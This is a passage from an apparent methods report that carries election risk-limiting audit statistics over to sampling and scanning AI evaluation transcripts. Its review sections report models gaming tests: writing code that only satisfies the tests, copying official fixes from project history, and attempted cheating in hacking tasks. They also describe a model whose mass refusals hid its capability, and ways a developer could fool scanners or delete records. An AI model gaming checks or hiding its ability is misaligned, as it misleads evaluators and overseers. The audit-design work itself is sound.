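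A 10% risk limit means that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 10% chance of failing to correct it. This is sometimes misread as a 10% chance that the final result is wrong. If one reported outcome in 100 were wrong, audits with this limit would leave at most one in 1,000 uncorrected. An audit can't make a correct outcome wrong, because only a full hand count can overturn the machine count. The actual risk is usually well below the limit, since the limit has to cover the hardest case, a near tie.

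### Ballot polling and ballot comparison

A *ballot-polling* audit works like an opinion poll of the ballots. Lindeman and Stark describe a version with a 10% risk limit. The auditors keep a running number, T, which starts at 1. Suppose the machines gave the winner 60% of the vote. The auditors subtract one percentage point to allow for small errors, which leaves 59%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 2 × 0.59, or 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41, or 0.82. If T rises above 9.9, the auditors confirm the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner at the start would be enough to confirm the result, because 1.18¹⁴ is 10.15.

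In a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.18 or 0.82, which average 1. As with the fair bets in a risk-limiting financial audit, T then has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller.

A *ballot-comparison* audit needs more from the voting system, which must report how it read each ballot. The auditors draw a ballot, read it themselves and compare. An error that inflated the winner's lead is an overstatement. It counts as two votes if the machine gave a loser's vote to the winner, and one if the machine missed a vote for a loser. An error in the other direction is an understatement. The *diluted margin*, m, is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. At a 10% risk limit, the auditors can stop after n ballots if

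n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

where o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements found so far, and u₁ and u₂ are the understatements. With no discrepancies, this is 4.8/m.

Most of the 4.8 comes from the zero-finding formula. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so a wrong outcome requires errors on at least a share m/2 of the ballots. Ruling out that share at 10% risk takes a sample of about 2.3/(m/2), or 4.6/m, ballots with no errors. The remaining 0.2 comes from a safety factor that lets the audit continue after an error instead of failing.

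Lindeman and Stark give the example of a contest with 10,000 ballots, in which the winner received 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. The diluted margin is 5%, so 96 matching ballots are enough. A single one-vote overstatement raises the requirement to 124, and a single two-vote overstatement raises it to 236. If the contest had ten million ballots and the same 5% margin, the auditors would still need 96, because overturning the 500,000-vote lead would still take errors on 2.5% of the ballots.

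The margin matters far more. The table assumes two candidates, no invalid ballots and a correct result:

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballot polling, average sample | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

Halving the margin roughly doubles the sample needed for a comparison audit and quadruples it for a polling audit. A polling audit still needs few ballots when the margin is wide. Barack Obama won 61.1% of the vote in California in 2008, and auditors could have confirmed his win by reading about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

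### Looking after every ballot

Both methods let auditors check the evidence after each ballot and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this. Suppose two candidates are exactly tied, and an auditor calculates a new interval for one candidate's share after every 100 ballots. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true value of 50%. The chance that at least one interval excludes it is about 19% over the first ten intervals and about 37% over the first 100. An auditor who stops at the first interval that excludes 50% will therefore often declare a winner in a tied race.

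A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each draw, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) applies this idea to election audits. A ballot for the reported winner counts as 1, a ballot for the loser as 0 and any other ballot as ½, so the reported winner really won if the average over all ballots cast is above ½. The auditor confirms the result once the whole interval is above ½.

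Suppose the reported winner didn't win, so the true average is ½ or less. Any interval wholly above ½ then excludes the true average. The chance that any interval in the sequence excludes the true average is at most 5%, so the chance of wrongly confirming the result is also at most 5%, however the auditor decides when to stop.

The intervals come from the betting accounts that Shekhar and colleagues later adapted to transactions of unequal value. For each possible average μ, the account after t ballots is

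Mₜ(μ) = Π (1 + λᵢ (Xᵢ − Cᵢ)), for i = 1, …, t

where Xᵢ is the value of the i-th ballot, Cᵢ is the value to expect for it if μ is correct, and λᵢ is the size of the bet. Lindeman and Stark's T is a simple case, with μ = ½ and every bet at 0.36, since 1 + 0.36 × ½ is 1.18. An auditor can change the size of the bets along the way, but only on the basis of ballots already read. Bets based on badly wrong vote totals may slow the audit down, but they don't raise the risk limit.

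The auditor may also keep reading ballots after confirming the result, or stop sampling at any time and order a full count, without raising the risk. In an illustration from the 2019 Canadian election, Waudby-Smith and colleagues confirmed the Liberal win in the district of Waterloo after sampling roughly 160 of 63,708 votes. They tested the Liberals against each of six opponents and needed no correction for the number of tests, because the audit confirms the result only when the winner has beaten every opponent. If the reported winner did not actually beat one of them, the chance of confirming all six wins is no higher than the chance of confirming that false one.

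### Testing a decision about a model

A safety evaluation often supports a decision, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, and reports a success rate of 2% in 100,000 attempts. The release would still be justified if the true rate were 2.4%. An inspector can therefore test whether the rate is below 5% without establishing that it is 2%.

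For the decision to be wrong, the developer must have recorded at least 3,000 successful attacks as failures, which is 3% of the archive. A zero-finding sample of 99 transcripts can rule that out at 95% confidence. To show that the true rate is no more than 2.1%, the inspector would have to read 2,995. Results closer to the threshold need larger samples:

| Reported success rate | Distance from the 5% threshold | Clean transcripts needed |
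|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | 74 |
| 2% | 3 points | 99 |
| 4% | 1 point | 299 |
| 4.9% | 0.1 point | 2,995 |

These samples fail if they contain a single discrepancy, but a betting rule can allow for some. In the 2% example, the inspector could start an account at 1, multiply it by 1.0258 for each correct transcript, and divide it by 6 for each missed success. If 3% of transcripts are missed successes, these bets are fair, so the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The inspector can confirm the decision when the account reaches 20, which takes 118 transcripts with no discrepancies, 189 with one or 261 with two.

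An inspector could also test a claim that the model stayed below its threshold on each of five evaluations. As with the six opponents in Waterloo, the inspector can use a 5% risk for each and confirm the claim only if all five pass.

An election has to produce a winner, so an inconclusive audit leads to a full count. The equivalent for an AI evaluation, reading all 100,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, would take nearly 17,000 hours. But a regulator doesn't have to reach a verdict and can leave the claim unconfirmed until the developer regrades the archive or provides better evidence. Doing so doesn't increase the risk of passing a false claim.

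This approach works less well for rare events. In the Codex example, with invented counts of 200 flags for Astra and 400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 200 wrong scores among the two models' 108,000 transcripts could erase Astra's lead. That margin is less than 0.2%, so confirming that Astra had fewer flags would take checking about 1,600 transcripts and finding no wrong scores.

The developer also has to set the threshold before seeing the results, or it could choose one that makes the margin wide. As in a recount, the inspector needs rules for interpreting each record before the audit begins. These rules are harder to write for a long transcript than for a mark on a ballot.

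### Ballots that cannot be found

To draw a ballot at random, auditors need a *ballot manifest*, which lists the batches of ballots and how many each contains, and serves as the sampling frame. If the random number is 17,256, the manifest might point to the 142nd ballot in batch 89. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) regards the manifest's accuracy as no less important than the integrity of the ballots, and warns against taking the manifest from the equipment that produced the vote records.

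*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives an example of how deleting records can defeat an audit. Scaled up a thousandfold, the example has 49,000 votes for candidate W and 51,000 for candidate L. Somebody deletes the electronic records of 4,000 votes for L and shortens the manifest to match, so W appears to win by 2,000. A comparison audit that samples from the remaining 96,000 records needs 231 ballots. All of them match their records, so the audit confirms the wrong winner. An AI developer who deletes the worst transcripts before offering the rest for sampling undermines an audit in the same way.

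Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose a simple defence. The auditors use another source, such as the signatures of voters who checked in, to set an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, and draw random numbers up to that limit. If a number leads to a ballot they can't find or the manifest doesn't list, they count it in the way least favourable to the reported winner, which means a vote for every loser in a polling audit and a two-vote overstatement in a comparison audit.

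Auditors protect the risk limit by treating every empty place in the manifest as the worst possible ballot for the reported winner. If the upper limit on the number of ballots is exact, there are as many empty places as unlisted ballots. Assigning each unlisted ballot to an empty place would give every ballot the same chance of selection, so the ordinary audit would be valid. Changing the votes on those ballots to whatever would hurt the reported winner most can only weaken the evidence for the winner, so the audit would be no more likely to stop early. The auditors' rule has the same effect as these two steps. If the upper limit is too high, the extra empty places make the audit stricter.

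In the example, auditors who knew that 100,000 people had voted would draw numbers from 1 to 100,000. About one draw in 25 would match no ballot, and each such draw would add 350 ballots to the required sample. The audit would almost certainly end in a full count. Bañuelos and Stark would investigate sooner, because the number of missing ballots exceeds the lead. They also recommend an investigation if the manifest lists more ballots than people cast, because no statistical adjustment can fix that.

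The rule goes further than the PCAOB's treatment of missing documents, because it also covers records that were never on the list. For evaluation records, the inspector would count every missing transcript as a successful attack. If 500 of the 100,000 attempts had no transcript, the margin in the earlier example would shrink from 3 points to 2.5. But the method depends on an outside count of the developer's attempts. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could work without an upper limit on the total.

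Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins, preparing a good manifest by hand takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time. They suggest weighing or measuring the stacks of ballots to get a rough count, then recounting a random sample of batches to test the machines' more precise figures. In their model, this method makes a comparison audit in California with a 3% margin about 438 times faster.

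### Audits in practice

In November 2011, Merced County, California, audited a mayoral election that Stan Thurston had won by 194 votes. The county's machines couldn't report how they had read individual ballots, so officials made digital images of all 7,120, and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret them. Wang found that Thurston led by 192 votes, a diluted margin of 2.7%. Before drawing the sample, the auditors published his interpretation of every ballot online so anyone could check that nobody changed it later.

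Four people then contributed two digits each to a seed, the starting number for a public random-number program, so that no single person could control the draw and anyone with the seed could repeat it. The minimum sample was 178, and the auditors drew 198 to allow for one overstatement and one understatement. All 198 matched Wang's interpretations, so the audit stopped, confirming the outcomes of both the mayoral race and a city council race. An AI inspector could use almost the same procedure, with the developer committing to every score before anyone chooses the seed.

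Georgia's audit in November 2026 was much larger. State employees started it by rolling 20 ten-sided dice, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that auditors checked 20 contests at a 5% risk limit and counted 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches. The hand count matched the machine count on 99.98% of the votes checked.

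Georgia's 2022 audit had to tabulate more than 231,000 ballots because the state compares totals for whole batches. Stark (2023) calculates that a method based on single ballots would have needed about 1,300. Reading more ballots from the same batch adds little information, and Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 randomly chosen ballots as from 100 entire precincts. An inspector who reads whole evaluation runs to check an overall rate would waste effort in the same way.

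### When the paper is not trustworthy

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit that same month, after James Talarico won a Senate seat by 12 percentage points. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, objected that such an audit "only looks at a fraction of the votes". This objection is weak because reversing a 12-point win would take errors on about 6% of the ballots, and a comparison audit could rule that out at a 10% risk limit by checking only about 40 ballots and finding no errors. Joe Oltmann, an activist who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, also wanted a full hand count, but he asked for the chain-of-custody records too. That request is more reasonable, because a random sample can't show whether somebody added, removed or replaced ballots before the draw.

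Stark (2024), who helped invent these audits, discusses Georgia's 2020 presidential election and argues that without a trustworthy record of the vote, no procedure can limit the risk of certifying a wrong outcome, and audits can become "security theater". He adds that confirming one contest's outcome doesn't show that any other was right. Likewise, an inspector who confirms a claim about cyberattacks hasn't shown that a claim about medical advice is correct.

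Officials can first test the paper trail with a *compliance audit*, in which they check whether staff followed the rules for protecting the ballots and whether the number of ballots agrees with the number of voters. Lindeman and Stark warn that the risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" if the compliance audit doesn't produce good evidence that the ballots are intact.

Georgia officials also replied that their 2020 audit had uncovered batches that nobody had scanned and memory cards that nobody had uploaded. In the interview *Fight to Vote*, Stark answers that officials should have found these through basic ballot accounting before the audit began. The discoveries were useful, but Stark is right that the accounting should come first, because officials can't draw a valid random sample from an incomplete inventory.

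When the paper trail is imperfect, an audit can show only whether the machines counted the surviving ballots well enough to identify the winner on those ballots. An audit of evaluation records has the same limit, and the records are usually weaker evidence than ballots. Voters can check their own ballots before casting them, but outsiders rarely watch a model attempt a task. The developer's software usually writes the transcript, assigns the score and maintains the index that the inspector would sample from.

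## Machine-assisted review of AI evaluation transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents take longer to review than ballots, which an election official can read in seconds. A transcript often runs to more than 10,000 words, much of it commands and program output, and a reader may need to know the intended solution to judge whether the score is right. Evaluators have therefore started to use language models, called scanners, to do much of the reading. Each scanner looks for one kind of problem, such as a refusal or a copied answer.

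Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, also use the word for programs that search for fixed phrases, and they show how much such a program can miss. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find transcripts in which a model had refused a hacking task. This found a few, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals without any obvious keyword. A language model can recognise a refusal in almost any wording, but it also makes mistakes, so an inspector who relies on one needs to know how often it misses what it was meant to find.

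### What large reviews have found

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and published the transcripts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 29,923 attempts by 54 models.

Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent to scan only 2,184 of their transcripts, about a tenth, and found problems that weren't visible in the scores. Some agents found a benchmark's answers online, and others booked flights with the wrong credit card. In a test of airline customer service, the program that ran the agents showed each model some worked examples, a few of which came from the test itself. The program was part of the benchmark's official code, and the researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it before they threw out the results.

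Statistical screening would probably have missed this leak, because every run with that program had the same fault. A fault that appears in every record is the easiest kind for a reader to find, because reading one record is enough if the reader recognises the fault.

To check the scanner, people reviewed 116 flagged transcripts from three benchmarks and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. These percentages are the scanner's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. A scanner with perfect precision can still miss nine problems out of ten. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many problems their scanner missed, because missed problems are much harder to check in long transcripts.

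The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, from ten attempts by each of nine models at 71 hacking tasks. Staff first read a selection of failed attempts and noticed that one model, which they call B4, kept refusing. A chart of transcript lengths then showed that about 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

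The scoring program correctly marked those tasks as unsolved, but the institute could not conclude that B4 was unable to solve them. When the skill is dangerous, mistaking failure for inability makes a model look safer than it is. The institute did not need a scanner for the reading or the chart, but it did scan some transcripts with GPT-4.1, one message at a time, and spot-checked the output. Scanning 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per question, so scanning all 6,390 at that price would have cost about £2,100 per question. The institute concedes that a better protocol would include a sampling procedure that puts a statistical limit on how common each problem is.

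The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the full study, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off the provider's policy detector in 30%. In the full study, both figures appear to belong to a single model, B5, a small mismatch of the kind an inspector looks for. The summary also leaves out B4's much higher refusal rate.

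The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes its tool, which gives three language models the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counts as a detection.

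On 498 software tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without fixing the problem, and o3 passed two by looking up a newer version of the code. One hacking task asked for an exploit that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. People confirmed every successful case CAISI reported, but the centre warns that "false negatives are still a possibility". Someone who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts at random would have missed all five cases about 59% of the time.

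Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 results for five newer models on hacking tasks. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The institute tested its scanner on cheating that people had already found, and treats these rates as lower bounds. According to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, it also maintains that no model has yet got cheating past the manual review behind its published results. The institute can't really know that, because a case the reviewers missed would not be in its records.

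Cheating can account for a large part of a published score. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a review that flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on one software benchmark because the model had exploited the project's version history. The paper argues that this inflation stays hidden unless the evaluator audits the transcripts and reports the cheating next to the pass rate.

### Testing scanners against people

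The most useful study for an inspector measures what scanners miss. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for four flaws that make an evaluation's results unreliable:

- Ground truth access: the model can get at the answer without doing the task. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, comments included.
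- Tool failure: the model fails because the software around it is broken.
- Guessing vulnerability: the model can pass by guessing from a few likely answers.
- Answer format ambiguity: the instructions leave out something the grader requires, so it marks a good answer wrong. One grader wanted "blue" and rejected "light blue".

Human graders scored each transcript 0 for no evidence of the flaw, 1 for possible evidence, 2 for a clear flaw that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the result, and 3 for a clear flaw that affects whether the model passes. Two scanners, built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the same scale. Mohl and colleagues counted a grade of 2 or 3 as a flaw. This is a little too broad for an inspector, because a transcript graded 2 may still support its score and so not be a discrepancy.

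The researchers expected flaws to be rare and a simple random sample to contain few of them. They therefore used a scanner to divide each benchmark's transcripts into flagged and unflagged groups, and aimed to have people read 25 from each group. Readers find more flaws per hour this way, but reading a much larger share of the flagged transcripts distorts the raw counts. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by giving each transcript read a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of transcripts it represents.

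Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People read 25 of the flagged transcripts and confirm 20 flaws, then read 25 of the 900 unflagged ones and find one flaw. Each flagged transcript they read represents four, and each unflagged one represents 36, so the scanner caught an estimated 80 flaws and missed 36, a sensitivity of 80/116, or 69%. Ignoring these weights would give 20/21, or 95%. The weighted estimate depends heavily on chance. It would have been 100% if the 25 unflagged transcripts had contained no flaws, and 53% if they had contained two.

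In the real data, the correction lowered GPT-5.4's sensitivity to answer format flaws from 70% (14 of the 20 flaws that people confirmed) to a weighted 25%. The table gives the weighted results on the test set. Each cell shows sensitivity, then *specificity*, the share of clean transcripts that the scanner leaves unflagged.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher of the two grades | Average grade, rounded down |
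|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 70% / 84% | 42% / 95% | 75% / 80% | 39% / 96% |
| Answer format ambiguity | 25% / 97% | 45% / 89% | 61% / 87% | 15% / 98% |
| Guessing vulnerability | 93% / 86% | 44% / 94% | 93% / 83% | 52% / 96% |
| Tool failure | 74% / 89% | 17% / 92% | 78% / 83% | 10% / 97% |

The worst single-scanner result was Sonnet 4.6's on tool failures. It flagged 17% of the transcripts that had the flaw and 8% of those that didn't, so a flag was only weak evidence of a tool failure. Averaging the two scanners' grades lowered sensitivity to 10%. Both sensitivity estimates are based on only ten confirmed tool failures, and their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0% to 46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% to 32% for the average. GPT-5.4 caught far more tool failures, but about five in six of its flags were wrong.

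Many mistakes came from a lack of knowledge about how a benchmark works. CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific results, leaves out some software packages on purpose, and GPT-5.4 often reported their absence as a tool failure. In a simulated conversation with a shop, a customer mentioned which order contained a tablet, and GPT-5.4 mistook the remark for a leaked answer and gave it a 3, while the human grade was 0. NIST suggests that benchmark developers distribute their solutions in a machine-readable format to give scanners more information.

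### Sample sizes for an imperfect reader

The zero-finding formula from the first section assumed a reader who recognises every discrepancy. For a reader with sensitivity s, the effective discrepancy rate is p × s, because a draw must land on a discrepancy and the reader must then notice it. The formula becomes

n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − p × s)

With a tolerable rate (p) of 5%, a risk of 5% and a sensitivity (s) of 80%, p × s is 0.04 and the sample size n is 2.996/0.0408, which rounds up to 74. With a sensitivity of 50%, p × s is 0.025 and n is 119. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 transcripts for human readers and about 120 for scanners, on the same assumptions. For a tolerable rate of 2.5%, their appendix gives samples of 99 for a perfect reader and 199 for a scanner with 50% sensitivity. Those sizes are correct for a rate of 3%, but for 2.5% they should be 119 and 239.

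| Sensitivity | Sample for a 5% tolerable rate | Sample for a 1% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |
| 25% | 239 | 1,197 |
| 17% | 351 | 1,761 |
| 10% | 598 | 2,995 |

Mohl and colleagues assumed the 80% and 50% figures. They call the 50% conservative, but five of the eight single-scanner results in their test were lower. An inspector using Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures would need 351 transcripts at the measured sensitivity of 17%. The confidence interval extends down to zero sensitivity, at which no sample would be large enough.

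The formula also assumes that people check every flag and dismiss the false ones. Without that step, a scanner with 89% specificity would raise about 13 false alarms in 119 clean transcripts, so even a clean archive would almost certainly fail.

The formula also assumes that the archive has the same mix of obvious and subtle discrepancies as the test set. A scanner with 50% sensitivity might have an even chance of catching each discrepancy, or it might catch every obvious one and miss every subtle one. The formula is correct for both scanners if the mix is the same, but if all the discrepancies in the archive are subtle, the second scanner will find none of them, however many transcripts it reads.

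### Measuring sensitivity costs more than using it

An inspector who knows that a scanner's sensitivity is 50% can test a 5% tolerable rate with 119 transcripts. Estimating the sensitivity takes much more work, because the inspector can measure it only on transcripts that contain real discrepancies. With 100 confirmed discrepancies, the estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contain a discrepancy, people have to read about 1,000 to find 100, which takes about 167 hours at ten minutes each, and if only 1% do, they have to read about 10,000.

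The readers also can't use the scanner to find the 100, because they would then find only the discrepancies it can detect. Reading flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, as Mohl and colleagues did, avoids this problem and saves some time. They still confirmed only 62 cases of ground truth access, 20 of answer format ambiguity, 19 of guessing vulnerability and 10 of tool failure.

Planting known discrepancies takes less work, but the planted ones may be too easy to detect. While developing their scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave some models the solution in advance. The models often ignored it and worked out their own, so the transcripts contained nothing for the scanners to detect. When the researchers told models to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners nearly always detected this, but real cheating is seldom so open. Confirmed discrepancies from earlier inspections would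 make a fairer test.

Another option is to compare a scanner's findings with errors that other people have already corrected. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor on a benchmark whose maintainers had separately proposed fixes for 21 problems. The auditor, which had not seen the fixes, found 14 of the 21 (67%). With so few problems, the true rate could be from about 45% to 83%. The maintainers may also have missed some problems, and the auditor was looking for badly designed tasks rather than wrongly scored transcripts.

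A sensitivity figure from one archive may not hold for another. In Mohl and colleagues' study, sensitivity varied with the flaw, the scanner's model and the benchmark.

### Scanning everything, then sampling both piles

An inspector can avoid depending on a borrowed sensitivity figure by using *two-phase sampling*. First the scanner reads every transcript and sorts the archive into a flagged pile and an unflagged pile. Then people read a random sample from each. If the scanner flags F transcripts and leaves U unflagged, and people find a discrepancies in m flagged transcripts and b in n unflagged ones, the estimated total is

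F × a/m + U × b/n

This is inverse-probability weighting again, with each flagged reading standing for F/m transcripts and each unflagged reading for U/n.

Suppose a scanner reads a million transcripts and flags 20,000. People read 400 of the flagged transcripts and confirm discrepancies in 100, which suggests about 5,000 in the whole flagged pile. They also read 300 of the 980,000 unflagged transcripts and find none. The estimate for the unflagged pile is therefore zero, but by the rule of three, 300 clean readings rule out only rates above about 1%, or 9,800 transcripts. The scanner may have caught anywhere from about a third of the discrepancies (5,000 of 14,800) to all of them. If the people recognise only 80% of the discrepancies they read, the upper limit for the unflagged pile rises to 1.25%, or 12,250 transcripts.

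The scan was still worth doing. Without it, reading 700 random transcripts would have found only three or four of those 5,000 discrepancies, whereas reading 400 from the flagged pile found 100. If the developer's claim allowed for at most 1,000 discrepancies in the archive, those 100 would be enough to refute it.

Confirming a claim is much harder. If a scan flags nothing, the inspector still has nearly as much to read as before, because the rule of three applies to the unflagged transcripts just as it does to the whole archive. To reduce the limit from 9,800 to 980, the inspector would have to read about 3,000 transcripts and find all of them clean.

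If the inspector knew that the scanner's sensitivity was at least 70%, meaning that it caught at least 70% of the discrepancies in the archive, then 5,000 discrepancies in the flagged pile would imply at most about 2,100 in the unflagged pile. But establishing the sensitivity for this archive requires finding out how many discrepancies the scanner missed in it, which is the inspector's original question.

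Reviewers can spend more time on the parts of the unflagged pile that seem most likely to contain discrepancies. Dubois and colleagues suggest successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that nearly ran out of messages, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The weighting accounts for this as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection. But a discrepancy in a lightly sampled part carries a very large weight. If a transcript had a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, a discrepancy in it adds 5,000 to the estimate.

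### When human graders disagree

All of these methods treat the human grade as correct. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their graders often had reasonable disagreements and settled ambiguous cases as a group. In one case, a model had to break into a web application and did so with a secret key apparently memorized from training data. The grader gave this a 1, unsure whether it was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge.

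For the test set, the graders could also see what the scanners had written. This probably helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it may have pulled their grades towards the scanners' and made the scanners look better. The calculation also leaves out flaws that both the graders and the scanners missed, which makes the scanners look better than they are. Studies of source data verification have the same gap.

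Disagreement matters in practice because a single reported discrepancy fails a zero-finding sample. If graders wrongly see a discrepancy in 1% of sound transcripts, a sample of 300 from a perfect archive will fail 95% of the time. The best remedy is for two people to grade the same transcripts separately, before either sees the scanner's output, and for a third to settle their differences under rules written in advance.

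Some cases will remain unresolved, and the inspector can then report the result both with and without counting them as discrepancies. Suppose 300 transcripts contain no clear discrepancies and four disputed ones. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the discrepancy rate is 1% if the disputed cases don't count and about 3% if they do. If the developer's claim holds under both limits, the dispute doesn't change the conclusion.

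### Errors that scanners share

A scanner may have the same blind spots as the model whose transcripts it reads, especially if one company trained both. If a model wrongly treats deleting a file as within its permissions, a scanner from the same family may well make the same mistake. Running the same scanner again won't help much, since Mohl and colleagues found that repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other considerably more than they did with Sonnet 4.6.

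Scanners from different companies seem to make partly different mistakes. On ground truth access, GPT-5.4 missed 30% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58%. If their misses were unrelated, the share missed by both would be about 17% (0.30 × 0.58), but it was 25%. This suggests that their misses are related, though with 62 confirmed cases the gap could be partly chance. A second company's scanner is therefore worth adding, but multiplying the two miss rates would understate the share of cases that both miss.

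The software around a scanner can fail too. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes an audit that altered benchmark questions to see whether models' scores would change. For two benchmarks, one type of alteration never reached the program that did the scoring, yet a check elsewhere in the code suggested that nearly all of these alterations had worked. The problem was not visible in the reported numbers. Similarly, a scanner that receives only the first half of each transcript will return normal-looking results. An inspector can test for this by sending a few known discrepancies through the whole system, including one near the end of a long transcript.

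Some failures don't show in any single transcript. DebugML's *Agentic safety testing* presents Meerkat, which groups similar transcripts and searches across them, because judges that read one at a time miss problems such as a misuse campaign spread over many sessions. Any person or scanner reading transcripts one at a time has close to zero sensitivity to these problems, so the inspector would have to sample whole groups of related transcripts.

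### A developer who knows the scanner

Mohl and colleagues published their scanners, so a developer could run them on its own archive before an inspection and rewrite whatever they flag. The developer could also train a model until the scanner no longer flags its transcripts, whether or not the model's behaviour has improved. The scanner's measured sensitivity would then no longer apply, because the discrepancies left in the archive would be the ones it can't detect. Keeping the scanner secret offers some protection, and so does choosing it only after the developer has handed over a fixed archive.

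Two-phase sampling offers more protection because it doesn't depend on the scanner being accurate. If the scanner misses a discrepancy, the transcript goes into the unflagged pile, where every transcript has the same chance of selection. If a developer hid discrepancies in 2% of the example's 980,000 unflagged transcripts, or 19,600 of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one 99.8% of the time. Readers who recognise only 80% of discrepancies would still catch at least one about 99% of the time. Fooling the scanner helps the developer only if the inspector skips the unflagged pile or the number of hidden discrepancies is small. With 1,960 hidden discrepancies, a sample of the same size would include at least one only 45% of the time.

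A developer can also run the scanner first and delete what it flags, which leaves those transcripts in neither pile.

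## Omitted transcripts and unreported runs

Scanning or reading an archive will not reveal a transcript that is no longer in it. Financial auditors face the same problem with purchases and sales that a company leaves off its books. The PCAOB's sampling standard requires an auditor looking for omitted items to select "from a source in which the omitted items are included". For example, the auditor can look for unrecorded purchases by starting from later payments and checking whether the company had recorded each debt, and for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. Asking customers to confirm the debts already in the ledger would reveal false entries but not missing ones.

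Suppose a developer launches 1,000,000 attacks on its model, and somebody then deletes the transcripts of 1,000 successful attacks and changes the index and totals to match. The remaining 999,000 transcripts are genuine and correctly scored, so the probability of detecting the deletion is zero for a sample of any size, even the whole archive. An honest developer who launched only those 999,000 attacks would have exactly the same archive.

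Careless deletions leave traces. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes software that tests language models as graders and saves a summary of each run next to the results. If the summary doesn't match the number of rows in the results file, somebody interrupted or filtered the run. But anyone who can delete rows can probably edit the summary too. The software also saves start and end times, which an inspector can compare with a log kept elsewhere. That comparison is more useful because the log is an *independent frame*, a list of what the developer ran from a source outside the archive.

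### Where an independent list could come from

The inspector has several possible lists to choose from, none of them complete:

| List | Who usually controls it | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | The developer's infrastructure team, or a cloud provider | Run the evaluation on other machines, or label it as debugging |
| Accelerator hours | The data-centre operator | Hide a small run among larger ones, or declare it as other work |
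| API billing records | The company that hosts the model | Use a second account, or host the model itself |
| Sequence numbers | Whoever runs the software that assigns them | Bypass that software, or delete the last numbers |
| Hashes registered at the start | Outside servers | Rehearse without registering |

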